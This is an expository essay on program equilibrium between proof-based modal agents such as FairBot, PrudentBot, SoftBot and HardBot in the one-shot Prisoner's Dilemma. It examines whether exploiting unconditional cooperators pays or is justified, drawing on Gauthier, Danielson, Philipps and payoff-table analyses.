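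The stages also show that no modal agent can get both the standard PrudentBot and WaitFairBot-0 to cooperate with it. PrudentBot cooperates with a modal agent X only if X defects against DefectBot at every stage from 1 on. X's move at stage 1 depends only on what its opponent does at stage 0, when both DefectBot and WaitFairBot-0 defect against everybody. So X also defects against WaitFairBot-0 at stage 1. PA therefore can't prove that X cooperates with WaitFairBot-0, so WaitFairBot-0 defects against X.

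The same idea works for larger K. WaitFairBot-K defects against everybody at every stage up to K, because the consistency of PA+K is false there. Up to that stage it looks just like DefectBot. Suppose X defects against DefectBot from stage n on, and K is at least n:

1. X's move at stage K depends only on earlier stages, where WaitFairBot-K and DefectBot do the same things. So X defects against WaitFairBot-K at stage K.
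2. WaitFairBot-K cooperates at a later stage only if X has cooperated at every stage from K up to that one.
3. X defected at stage K, so WaitFairBot-K never cooperates with X.

This proves that X and WaitFairBot-K don't reach mutual cooperation. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with WaitFairBot-0 but not with WaitFairBot-1 or any later one. A FairBot that uses PA+2 also cooperates with WaitFairBot-1, but not with any after that.

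### Does it matter if a program misses WaitFairBot?

As the table shows, WaitFairBot-0 defects against its own copy, and every other WaitFairBot does the same against its own. Two players who both submitted WaitFairBot-0 would get 1 each. So it isn't one of the programs that are unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies, and an author who wants to cooperate only with those programs can ignore it.

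It is also hard to see why anybody would submit WaitFairBot. Without its first condition, it would be a FairBot that uses PA+K and would cooperate with its copies. WaitFairBot's defection is easier to prove than its cooperation, but a program meant to be trusted by others should have the reverse property. PA proves that WaitFairBot-0 defects against DefectBot, which it can't prove about FairBot, but it can't prove that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates with any program, even CooperateBot.

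Barasz and colleagues use WaitFairBot to argue more generally that a modal agent has limited ability to predict its opponents, so it can mishandle ones that are complicated or slow enough. This concern applies even if nobody submits WaitFairBot.

One might still hope for a modal agent that reaches mutual cooperation with every unexploitable modal agent *that cooperates with its own copy*. This is impossible too, and two programs are enough to show it. One is FairBot. The other is one of the forum proposals for replacing PrudentBot, which defects if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that its move will match its opponent's. Call it MatchBot. It is unexploitable, and it cooperates with its copies. But no modal agent X reaches mutual cooperation with both:

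1. MatchBot defects against everybody at stage 0, because "PA proves a contradiction" is true there.
2. At later stages MatchBot cooperates only if X's move matched its own at every earlier stage. So X must defect against MatchBot at stage 0.
3. At stage 0, "PA proves p" is true for every p, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. X therefore defects against FairBot at stage 0 as well.
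4. So PA doesn't prove that X cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot defects.

FairBot and MatchBot have opposite requirements for cooperation, though neither was designed to punish other programs. FairBot cooperates only with programs that PA can prove will cooperate with it, and MatchBot cooperates only with modal agents whose cooperation PA can never prove.

### TrollBot

Some modal agents reward and punish other agents for how they treat third parties. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents don't make the same moves against all modal agents, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot.

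Such a third agent is easy to build. Suppose modal agent X cooperates with some modal agent W, and modal agent Y defects against W. For any match between modal agents, PA+m proves the outcome if m is large enough, so some PA+m proves that X cooperates with W. The third agent cooperates if PA+m proves that its opponent cooperates with W, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with X and defects against Y. To cooperate with Y and defect against X instead, it can look for a proof that its opponent *defects* against W.

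No modal agent does at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents, unless we count only opponents that can't tell the agents apart. PrudentBot gets an extra point by defecting against CooperateBot, but someone can write an opponent that defects against PrudentBot for doing so.

TrollBot itself is exploitable. A program that cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and defects against everybody else gets 4 from it. One might therefore hope to avoid the problem by considering only unexploitable programs. But two unexploitable programs can do the same thing as TrollBot:

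- **SoftBot** cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with SoftBot, and PA also proves that the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- **HardBot** cooperates if the opponent passes PrudentBot's two checks, and PA+2 also proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot.

SoftBot and HardBot are not from the literature. Both are modal agents, and both are unexploitable because they cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with them. Each also cooperates with its own copy. SoftBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so its copy passes the extra check, and Löb's theorem then implies that the two copies cooperate. HardBot defects against CooperateBot for the same reason as PrudentBot, and Barasz and colleagues note that PA+2 can prove this about PrudentBot.

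No program reaches mutual cooperation with both SoftBot and HardBot. SoftBot cooperates only if it can prove that the program cooperates with CooperateBot, HardBot cooperates only if it can prove that the program defects against CooperateBot, and no program does both. FairBot scores 3 against SoftBot and 1 against HardBot, and PrudentBot scores the reverse.

This would probably not trouble Barasz and colleagues, who think PrudentBot is good enough against the agents one might expect to meet and don't expect a program like TrollBot to arise naturally. They also leave open whether some natural definition of the best modal agent exists, and suggest that programs that can reason about *all* agents might avoid some of the obstacles. The argument from SoftBot and HardBot would still apply to such programs, though, because it doesn't depend on how a program reasons.

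### Limits on proof length

Programs that people can run have a limit on proof length, which causes a similar problem. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether a program that has searched for a proof of up to k characters and failed can always show, in at most k characters, that there was nothing to find. They use a program called AntiBot to show that it can't:

1. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
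2. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof would be false. So there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k characters.

A proof that AntiBot's search fails would also prove that AntiBot defects, so it can't fit into k characters either.

This matters when an opponent cooperates because its search failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

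Nobody knows whether the proof fits when the two programs have the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it fits, their proof system can prove in about n characters that it has no contradiction of up to about n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of such a proof must grow at least as fast as some power of n, but whether a proof of about n characters exists is an open question, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know. If DUPOC's proof fits, both players get 3. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 4, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

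Whether DUPOC cooperates with DBot depends on the same question. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC must prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails.

DUPOC loses nothing by refusing these two opponents, but it can lose when it meets PrudentBot with a limited search. To cooperate, PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search fails. If this proof is too long for PrudentBot's search, both programs defect and each gets 1 instead of 3.

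Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot can solve this by running its DefectBot check in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that with limits, no stronger system is available, and the check can only search for longer proofs. Against any particular DUPOC, this works if the check's limit is set far enough above DUPOC's own. But someone can always submit a DUPOC with a longer search, so no fixed limit works against all of them.

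### Earlier results from economics

Economists found similar limits before FairBot existed. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, studied Turing machines (idealised computers) that receive all the relevant information about a game and then play it. No Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all the machines are economic optimisers. Anderlini traces this to the impossibility of always deciding whether another player is rational.

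This is different from the contrarian argument. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either move, so DefectBot always gives the best reply. The difficulty comes from other games, such as matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of moves is the best reply for both players, so a program without random moves can't reply correctly in both roles when it plays its own copy. The contrarian produces a similar conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because X tries to match the contrarian's move while the contrarian tries not to match X's.

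*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) gives a more encouraging result for two agents who each use an algorithm to decide what to do, when both algorithms are common knowledge. It shows that an agent can act rationally if the games come from a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set requires a different algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

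### Cooperating with a chosen set of designs

Canning's result suggests that people writing players for program games should choose the opponents first and then the program. A program can be unexploitable and still cooperate with every opponent in a suitable set. For example, Oesterheld's theorem covers DUPOC, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and the modified PrudentBot, which all cooperate with one another for the right ε and θ.

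Players who settle on such a set also have no reason to abandon it together. The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot and PrudentBot form a *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because two defectors could both gain by switching to cooperation.

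The result depends on which opponents are in the set. The table below gives the payoff when each program on the left meets each program at the top. Both players get the same payoff in every match. PrudentBot uses the first system in brackets after its name to check that its opponent cooperates with it, and the second to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

| | FairBot (PA) | FairBot (PA+1) | PrudentBot (PA, PA+1) | WaitFairBot-0 | SoftBot | HardBot |
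|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot (PA)** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot (PA+1)** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot (PA, PA+1)** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot (PA, PA+2)** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the set consists of the two FairBots and the standard PrudentBot, FairBot (PA) and PrudentBot (PA, PA+2) both cooperate with every program in it. Both look for proofs of cooperation in the weakest system, PA. If the set contains WaitFairBot-0 instead of PrudentBot, FairBot (PA+1) is the better choice. The program's author has to guess whether PrudentBot or WaitFairBot-0 is more common, and PrudentBot seems a much safer guess.

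With the move to PA+2, PrudentBot gains cooperation with FairBot (PA+1) but loses it with HardBot. PrudentBot (PA, PA+2) defects against CooperateBot because PA+2 has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Showing that no such proof exists takes PA+3, but HardBot searches for proofs only in PA+2. Using a stronger system for HardBot's check could fix this.

An author can also add exceptions for particular opponents. Suppose FairBot (PA) is changed to cooperate whenever its opponent's text is exactly that of WaitFairBot-0. PA can prove that the changed program cooperates with WaitFairBot-0, so WaitFairBot-0 cooperates in return, and the exception is safe. The changed program still defects against DefectBot, so the standard PrudentBot still cooperates with it. It gets 3 against both PrudentBot and WaitFairBot-0, which no modal agent can do. But the exception works only for that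 exact text, and the author has to check each exception in advance, as with the list that extended CliqueBot.

With this exception, FairBot (PA) gets 3 from every program in the top row except HardBot. An exception for HardBot wouldn't help, because HardBot would still look for a proof that the program defects against CooperateBot. If the program did defect against CooperateBot, it would lose SoftBot's cooperation. An author whose set includes programs like both HardBot and SoftBot has to decide how to treat CooperateBot, even if no CooperateBot ever plays.

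## Does an unconditional cooperator deserve cooperation?

Philosophers argued about how to treat unconditional cooperators some twenty years before PrudentBot. David Gauthier held that a rational person cooperates with anybody who will cooperate in return. Peter Danielson objected that there is no reason to cooperate with somebody who would have cooperated anyway. FairBot roughly follows Gauthier's rule and PrudentBot roughly follows Danielson's, so much of the philosophers' dispute also applies to programs.

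### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier wanted to show that moral behavior can be rational even for people who care nothing about each other. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) credits him with pointing out in 1969 that contracts have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma when no state enforces them. Each party does better by breaking the contract, whatever the other party does. Philipps's example is plea bargaining in Germany, which was common at the time although the law didn't permit it. The judge could ignore the deal, and the defendant could make a false confession that incriminated an innocent person.

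In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always makes the move with the highest payoff, and so defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer plays her part in a joint plan, such as mutual cooperation, if the plan is fair and would leave her better off than if everybody acted as a straightforward maximizer. She must also expect to actually end up better off than that by playing her part.

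With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximizer would get 1 if everyone, including her, acted as a straightforward maximizer, because they would all defect. She expects 0 from cooperating with DefectBot, so she defects. She expects 3 from cooperating with CooperateBot, so she cooperates. Under Gauthier's conditions, she compares that 3 only with the 1 from mutual defection, not with the 4 she could get by defecting against CooperateBot.

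Gauthier's definition is therefore clear about unconditional cooperators, but his argument for adopting it doesn't support this part. He argues that being a constrained maximizer is advantageous because other people can often tell what kind of person they are facing, and they won't cooperate with a straightforward maximizer. He then infers that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. But an unconditional cooperator would cooperate with a straightforward maximizer too, so being disposed to cooperate with her gains a player nothing from her and lowers the player's score by 1 point per match.

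The disposition could still be advantageous if other people refused to deal with anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators. Gauthier's constrained maximizers wouldn't refuse, because each considers only whether her partner will cooperate with her. She would cooperate with someone known to exploit unconditional cooperators, as long as he cooperated with her.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

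Danielson's alternative is the reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only with people whose own cooperation depends on getting cooperation back. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. A conditionally cooperative merchant, who follows Gauthier's rule, always sells at a fair price but doesn't give anything away. A reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

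In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson tested such rules in computer tournaments. Tit for tat had won Robert Axelrod's earlier tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but Danielson didn't count it as moral, because it cooperates in order to benefit from later rounds. He had his players meet only once and let them find out each other's strategies. He wrote them in Prolog, a logic programming language, and let successful strategies spread as in evolution. The players also played other games, including Chicken, and could test and copy each other's principles.

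Danielson assumed that his players were purely self-interested. He didn't think people are like that, but if moral constraint benefits even selfish players, the case for it doesn't depend on kindness. He found that players who constrained themselves did better than amoral ones, although the nicest players didn't do best.

A reciprocal cooperator gets 1 point more than a constrained maximizer from each unconditional cooperator, just as PrudentBot gets 1 point more than FairBot. The comparison also depends on what happens when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Philipps argues that neither can safely cooperate first, because each is ready to exploit a partner who cooperates regardless. He thinks that when two people follow Gauthier's rule, either can safely go first.

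This is too hard on Danielson's rule. In the program game nobody goes first, and two PrudentBots cooperate just as two FairBots do.

Philipps's own solution is a default rule under which two players cooperate if they follow the same rule and that rule doesn't determine their moves. He notes that Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version.

Danielson's later paper, *Competition among cooperators* (2002), uses evolutionary models in which players with different reciprocal preferences compete in a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best possible cooperation. In some models the players raced each other to the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences changed in unstable cycles. When he built in mechanisms for reciprocity, hierarchies formed because players exploited fellow cooperators. A rule that looks for partners it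 can safely exploit may therefore find some that aren't CooperateBots.

In his encyclopedia entry "Artificial Morality", which shares its title with his book, Danielson wrote that in his 1992 work he had expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible to solve according to game theory, such as cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Others later expected less. Danielson also wrote that experiments and simulations in this field tend to make reciprocity and fairness more important and altruism less so, and that most human subjects will punish unfair actions even when doing so is irrational. This is evidence against cooperating with everybody, but weaker evidence for exploiting those who do, since people who punish unfairness might well consider the exploitation unfair too.

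### "A Moral Monster?"

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a moral monster, and Danielson took up the charge in a chapter called "A Moral Monster?". Philipps clarifies the charge by writing each rule as a list of responses to four kinds of partner. The table below also includes a rule he calls the second-degree bully, which suits the game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is the worst result for both. A driver therefore does best by swerving for someone who never will and driving straight at everybody who will swerve.

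| Partner's rule | Gauthier's rule | Danielson's rule | Second-degree bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | cooperate | defect | defect |
| **Cooperates with cooperators, defects against defectors** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| **Simple bully: defects against cooperators, cooperates with defectors** | defect | defect | defect |
| **Always defects** | defect | defect | cooperate |

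Danielson's rule differs from the second-degree bully's only in how it treats someone who always defects. Philipps also derives Danielson's rule by treating rules as strings of genes and crossing them, taking the simple bully's response to people who always cooperate and Gauthier's responses to everybody else.

The table also shows that Gauthier's rule responds to how the partner will act in this match, while Danielson's responds to the partner's own rule, including what the partner would do in situations that aren't occurring. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot cooperates with it, because CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot. Philipps thinks such rules look moral or immoral to us because they treat a person according to inner attitude instead of outward act.

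Danielson's answer to Gauthier was about the consequences for everybody else. Constrained maximizers support unconditional cooperators by cooperating with them. Straightforward maximizers prey on unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximizers indirectly support them as well. In a society of reciprocal cooperators, the unconditional cooperators disappear, and the straightforward maximizers disappear with them. On this account, unconditional cooperators do harm without meaning to, because they provide exploiters with a living. (Whether the payoffs work out this way in a population is a separate matter.)

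Gauthier compared this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps finds the reasoning disturbing when it is applied to real people. By that reasoning, we should, for example, get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He concludes that Danielson's attempt to derive morality from rationality fails at this point, but he takes the reasoning seriously because people do argue like this in law and politics. Jeremy Bentham used a similar argument to defend moneylenders who charge extortionate interest, saying that they shake people out of their sluggishness and make them responsible for themselves. He persuaded German liberals, who abolished criminal punishment for usury, but it was soon reinstated.

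Philipps's example isn't entirely fair to Danielson. Asylum seekers don't become victims by following a careless policy, and they can't avoid attacks by adopting a better one. But an unconditional cooperator might change its policy, particularly where players can copy each other's principles. Whoever submitted CooperateBot could have submitted FairBot instead and would have gotten a payoff of 3 against PrudentBot.

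A closer comparison is a company that always pays ransoms to hackers. It puts other companies at risk by making hacking profitable. This is at most a reason to stop the company from paying or to avoid doing business with it, and nobody would think it justifies stealing from the company. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only way to withdraw support from CooperateBot is to defect, which also steals from it. The reciprocal cooperator gets 4 and CooperateBot's player gets 0, just as when a straightforward maximizer defects.

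Danielson's answer also gives no reason to defect when there are no exploiters. Suppose a population contains only constrained maximizers, reciprocal cooperators and unconditional cooperators. The reciprocal cooperators still defect against the unconditional cooperators, even though there are no straightforward maximizers to starve, and so become exploiters themselves. Danielson's argument could fully justify his rule only if the rule checked whether exploiters are common.

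Someone who agrees with Gauthier can also punish those who defect against unconditional cooperators. Philipps describes a rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everybody else. He admits that this is too sweeping and suggests that such a rule might specialise in suppressing one other rule while relying on different rules for support. Program authors can punish more safely. SoftBot, for example, defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, yet SoftBot is unexploitable. Its author gives up 2 points by punishing PrudentBot.

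Philipps doubts that such arguments can ever end. For any rule, a more elaborate one can respond to it, and the number of possible rules grows from 16 at Danielson's level to 65,536 at the next. He suspects that rationality and morality can coincide at one level but will diverge again at a higher one, though he says nobody has proved this.

Philipps also gives a practical reason to pass up some opportunities for exploitation. If merchants give fair prices only to customers who bargain, everybody has to bargain, which is slow. He cites the sociologist Max Weber on American department stores, where customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price without haggling. The stores were a great commercial success, and according to Weber the idea originally had religious and moral motives. But this argument is about trust among many customers over a long time, so it doesn't apply directly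 to a single match between two programs.

### Exploiting bad play

Programmers reached Danielson's position from a different starting point, Binmore's remark that rational players should be able to exploit bad play. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore argues that a player must be able to deal with opponents who don't reason as he does. Otherwise he is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and says he would have won if his opponents had played correctly.

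Binmore's point is a good objection to the argument that rational players will cooperate because they think alike, since that argument doesn't cover opponents who think differently. But Binmore also considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, so people who defend PrudentBot accept only part of his view. They want to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot.

What counts as bad play is also less clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in bridge. In bridge, one side's mistake is the other side's gain, whoever the opponents are. CooperateBot earns 3 against FairBot, and no program can earn more. Against DefectBot it earns 0 instead of 1, which is clearly a mistake. Against PrudentBot it also earns 0, where FairBot earns 3, but only because PrudentBot's author decided to punish it. If all the other players submitted FairBots, CooperateBot would be as good a choice as any.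 An author can't justify defecting against CooperateBot by saying that it plays badly if it plays badly only against programs like the author's own.

### The cold virus

Barasz and colleagues think that people who want to reward CooperateBot for its trust are treating it too much like a person. They give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would prefer to stay at home to avoid infecting your friends. But the virus also has a "choice". It could mutate and make you so sick that you have to go to hospital, where there is a small chance that it would cause a major outbreak. You know that this is very unlikely.

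This can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, in which the virus's payoff is how far it spreads. Your payoff is the first number in each cell:

| | Virus stays mild ("cooperates") | Virus mutates ("defects") |
|---|---|---|
| **You go out ("cooperate")** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You stay at home ("defect")** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The virus stays mild whatever you do, so it is a CooperateBot, but nobody thinks you should repay it by infecting your friends. The example extends LaVictoire's point about rocks to things that show signs of pursuing goals. Barasz and colleagues think that almost any such thing, from a virus to a government, can be described as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma.

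This is a strong argument against a rule of cooperating with *everything* that fits the definition of an unconditional cooperator. If a thing has no interests, the person describing the game can assign it any payoffs. If somebody assigned the virus a payoff for dying out, staying at home would become the way to return its cooperation. A rule can't be a moral rule about viruses if it creates opposite obligations depending on how someone fills in the payoff table.

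However, the example is persuasive partly because of a feature that many unconditional cooperators don't share. Barasz and colleagues mention in a footnote that cold viruses stay mild because making people sicker would usually give the viruses fewer chances to spread. A real cold virus therefore gives up nothing by staying mild, so the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is easier to feel that we owe the virus nothing when it has made no sacrifice.

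The more important difference is that a program in a program game plays on behalf of somebody. When PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, CooperateBot itself loses nothing, but the player who submitted it gets 0 instead of 3. So even though CooperateBot is only a simple piece of code, it doesn't follow that defecting against it harms nobody. The cold-virus argument is about parts of the environment that happen to look like players, so it doesn't apply in the same way to a program submitted by a person.

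### Caring about the other player

Barasz and colleagues mention two changes that would alter the virus's case. If the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, it would be a conditional cooperator, and one might negotiate with it. If one cared about viruses roughly as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They say both points apply far more to humans than to viruses.

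Suppose a player adds w times the opponent's payoff to their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases cooperating is better if w is above 1/3, so a player who cares this much about the opponent should cooperate whatever the opponent does.

This is more than Gauthier's side wants, since such a player would also cooperate with DefectBot. To cooperate with CooperateBot but not with DefectBot, the player has to care more about people who cooperate. The evidence that Danielson discusses in his 2002 paper suggests that people are like this, since how subjects treat their opponents in bargaining games seems to depend on how altruistic they think the opponents are. Suppose w is 1/2 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector:

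| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

The player now does best by making the same move as the opponent. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because a player will cooperate if assured that the other will. Danielson's encyclopedia entry mentions experiments by Peter Kollock, published in 1998, that tested whether people achieve cooperation by seeing social dilemmas as this more benign game.

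Against CooperateBot, a player with these payoffs does better with FairBot than with PrudentBot, getting 4.5 instead of 4. No one has to give up any payoff or appeal to a theory of constrained maximization. But this doesn't help Gauthier, who wanted to give reasons to people who *don't* care about each other. Nor does it refute Barasz and colleagues, whose claim is about what to do when the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma after the payoffs include everything the player cares about.

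That leaves players who care somewhat, but less than the threshold. If w is 0.2, cooperating with CooperateBot is worth 3.6 and defecting is worth 4. Suppose the person who submitted CooperateBot did so on principle, knowing that some opponents would defect. Philipps calls the corresponding rule for people moral in an "irrational, maybe saintly fashion". Her cooperation doesn't depend on what others do, so neither of the two changes that Barasz and colleagues mention applies to her. Their argument puts her in the same position as the virus, though she has interests, makes a real sacrifice and can be betrayed. Anyone who thinks betraying her is wrong needs a reason that doesn't depend on getting something in return, and Gauthier's theory doesn't supply one.

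People who cooperate out of trust usually aren't unconditional cooperators. They cooperate because they expect the other person to, and would stop if they learned otherwise. They may look like CooperateBots because they cooperate without checking, but often they had no way to check, whereas CooperateBot receives its opponent's code and ignores it. PrudentBot's test is meant to separate the two cases, and it can do so if the trusting person's program would defect after reading DefectBot's code. Without access to code, a player who defects against everyone who seems too trusting will also betray people who would have refused to cooperate had they known what he was going to do.

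## Does defecting against unconditional cooperators pay?

In a match with CooperateBot, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. But other programs can read a defector's code, and some may refuse to cooperate with a program that exploits CooperateBots. Identifying CooperateBots also takes some work. And if people copy the programs that earn the most, exploiting CooperateBots will leave fewer of them to exploit. PrudentBot could therefore earn more points overall than FairBot, or fewer.

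### A program that protects CooperateBot

Other players can react safely by submitting SoftBot, a program that is not from the literature. SoftBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with SoftBot and with CooperateBot. The first condition makes SoftBot unexploitable.

SoftBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which passes both checks, and defects against DefectBot, which fails both. Its match with FairBot takes a few steps:

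1. PA proves from CooperateBot's code that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes the CooperateBot check.
2. So PA proves that SoftBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with SoftBot.
3. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that SoftBot does. Each program now needs only a proof about the other, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

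Two copies of SoftBot also cooperate. SoftBot and PrudentBot defect against each other, because PrudentBot fails the CooperateBot check. Here is what each of the three programs earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | SoftBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **SoftBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a share c of the opponents are CooperateBots, a share g are SoftBots, and the rest are DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. PrudentBot earns 1 point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 points less against each SoftBot. Its average payoff is therefore higher by c − 2g, which is positive only if c is more than 2g. Against 100 opponents that include 10 CooperateBots and 3 SoftBots, PrudentBot earns 4 points more than FairBot in total. With 8 SoftBots instead of 3, it earns 6 points less.

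The threshold depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator gave 5 points instead of 4, PrudentBot would gain 2 points from each CooperateBot and score higher overall whenever CooperateBots outnumbered SoftBots.

An author who cares only about points has no reason to prefer SoftBot to FairBot. SoftBot earns the same as FairBot against every program in the table except PrudentBot, against which it earns 2 less. If there are no PrudentBots around, SoftBot's author loses no points by choosing it over FairBot, and its presence discourages people from submitting PrudentBots. But once PrudentBots appear, SoftBot's author would do better to switch to FairBot, because punishing PrudentBots loses points and mainly benefits the players who submitted CooperateBots. PrudentBot's author should therefore worry about SoftBots mainly if some people care about how others treat CooperateBots, as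 Gauthier did.

Other people might take the opposite view and submit HardBots, which cooperate with PrudentBot and refuse FairBot. Each HardBot is worth 2 points to PrudentBot, so with a share h of HardBots, PrudentBot is ahead if c + 2h exceeds 2g. HardBot's author also loses 2 points against each FairBot by refusing it.

### When checking costs something

A model posted on a forum penalizes each program by a small amount ε for every level of reasoning depth. CooperateBot and DefectBot prove nothing, so their depth is 0. FairBot, which looks for a proof about its opponent's move, has depth 1. PrudentBot has depth 2, because its DefectBot check requires PA to prove a statement about what PA can prove.

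The model pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for exploiting a cooperator. The numbers here use the standard payoffs instead, which change the amounts but not the pattern. With ε = 0.03, each program on the left earns the following after the charge:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | **3** | 0 |
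| **DefectBot** | **4** | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2.97 | 0.97 | 2.97 | **2.97** |
| **PrudentBot** | 3.94 | 0.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The bold number in each column marks the best reply. If everybody submits PrudentBot, a player can save 0.03 by switching to FairBot, since there are no CooperateBots to exploit. If everybody submits FairBot, a player can save another 0.03 by switching to CooperateBot, since nobody defects. If everybody submits CooperateBot, the best reply is DefectBot, which is also the best reply to itself. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in which each player submits one of these four programs for certain. The model's author believed that this holds for all modal agents, but hadn't proved it.

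Players can do better if they choose their programs at random. Besides the equilibrium in which everybody submits DefectBot, the model has two others:

- Players submit FairBot with probability ε/2 (1.5% here) and otherwise DefectBot. Each player averages 1, no better than if everybody defected.
- Players submit CooperateBot with probability ε (3%), PrudentBot with probability ε/3 (1%) and FairBot otherwise (96%). Each player averages 2.97, which is what two FairBots get.

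In the good equilibrium, CooperateBot saves 0.03 points by not checking its opponents, but it loses 3 points whenever it meets a PrudentBot. This happens 1% of the time, so the two effects cancel out. PrudentBot loses 0.03 more points to checking than FairBot does, but it gains 1 extra point against CooperateBots, which are 3% of its opponents. Defecting against CooperateBots therefore only makes up for the points lost in identifying them.

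The mix remains an equilibrium even if players can submit any modal agent. To beat it, a program would have to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot at a depth of only 1, and an argument much like the proof of Theorem 4.10 rules this out. SoftBot wasn't in the model, but its depth is also 1, and it would average 2.95. Its penalty for reasoning is the same as FairBot's, and it loses 2 points against each PrudentBot.

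The charge is crude. One commenter objected that it should depend on the length of the proof or of the opponent's code, since proving that CooperateBot cooperates is easier than proving that FairBot does. A different charge would change the programs' shares in the equilibrium and might change which programs are in it.

### Do tolerated CooperateBots let defectors in?

Danielson defended exploiting unconditional cooperators on the grounds that they feed exploiters. The payoffs support this only in part. Suppose first that checking is free and the population consists of FairBots and a fraction c of CooperateBots, who all earn 3 in every match. A new DefectBot earns 4 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, an average of 1 + 3c. Defecting is therefore more profitable than cooperating only if more than two thirds of the population are CooperateBots.

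Nothing keeps the share of CooperateBots below two thirds, however, because FairBot earns no more than CooperateBot when there are no defectors. If the share drifts above that level, DefectBots can spread, but they hurt CooperateBots more than FairBots, since CooperateBot earns 0 against a DefectBot and FairBot earns 1. If programs spread according to what they earn, the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots falls while any DefectBots remain. Once there are fewer than two CooperateBots for every FairBot, DefectBots earn less than FairBots and start to die out. The population recovers by itself, though many players may do badly in the meantime.

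If checking lowers a bot's payoff by 0.03, tolerating CooperateBots becomes more dangerous. Without PrudentBots, CooperateBot earns more than FairBot whenever DefectBots make up less than 3% of the population, so CooperateBots displace FairBots. Once FairBots make up less than a third of the population, DefectBot earns more than CooperateBot.

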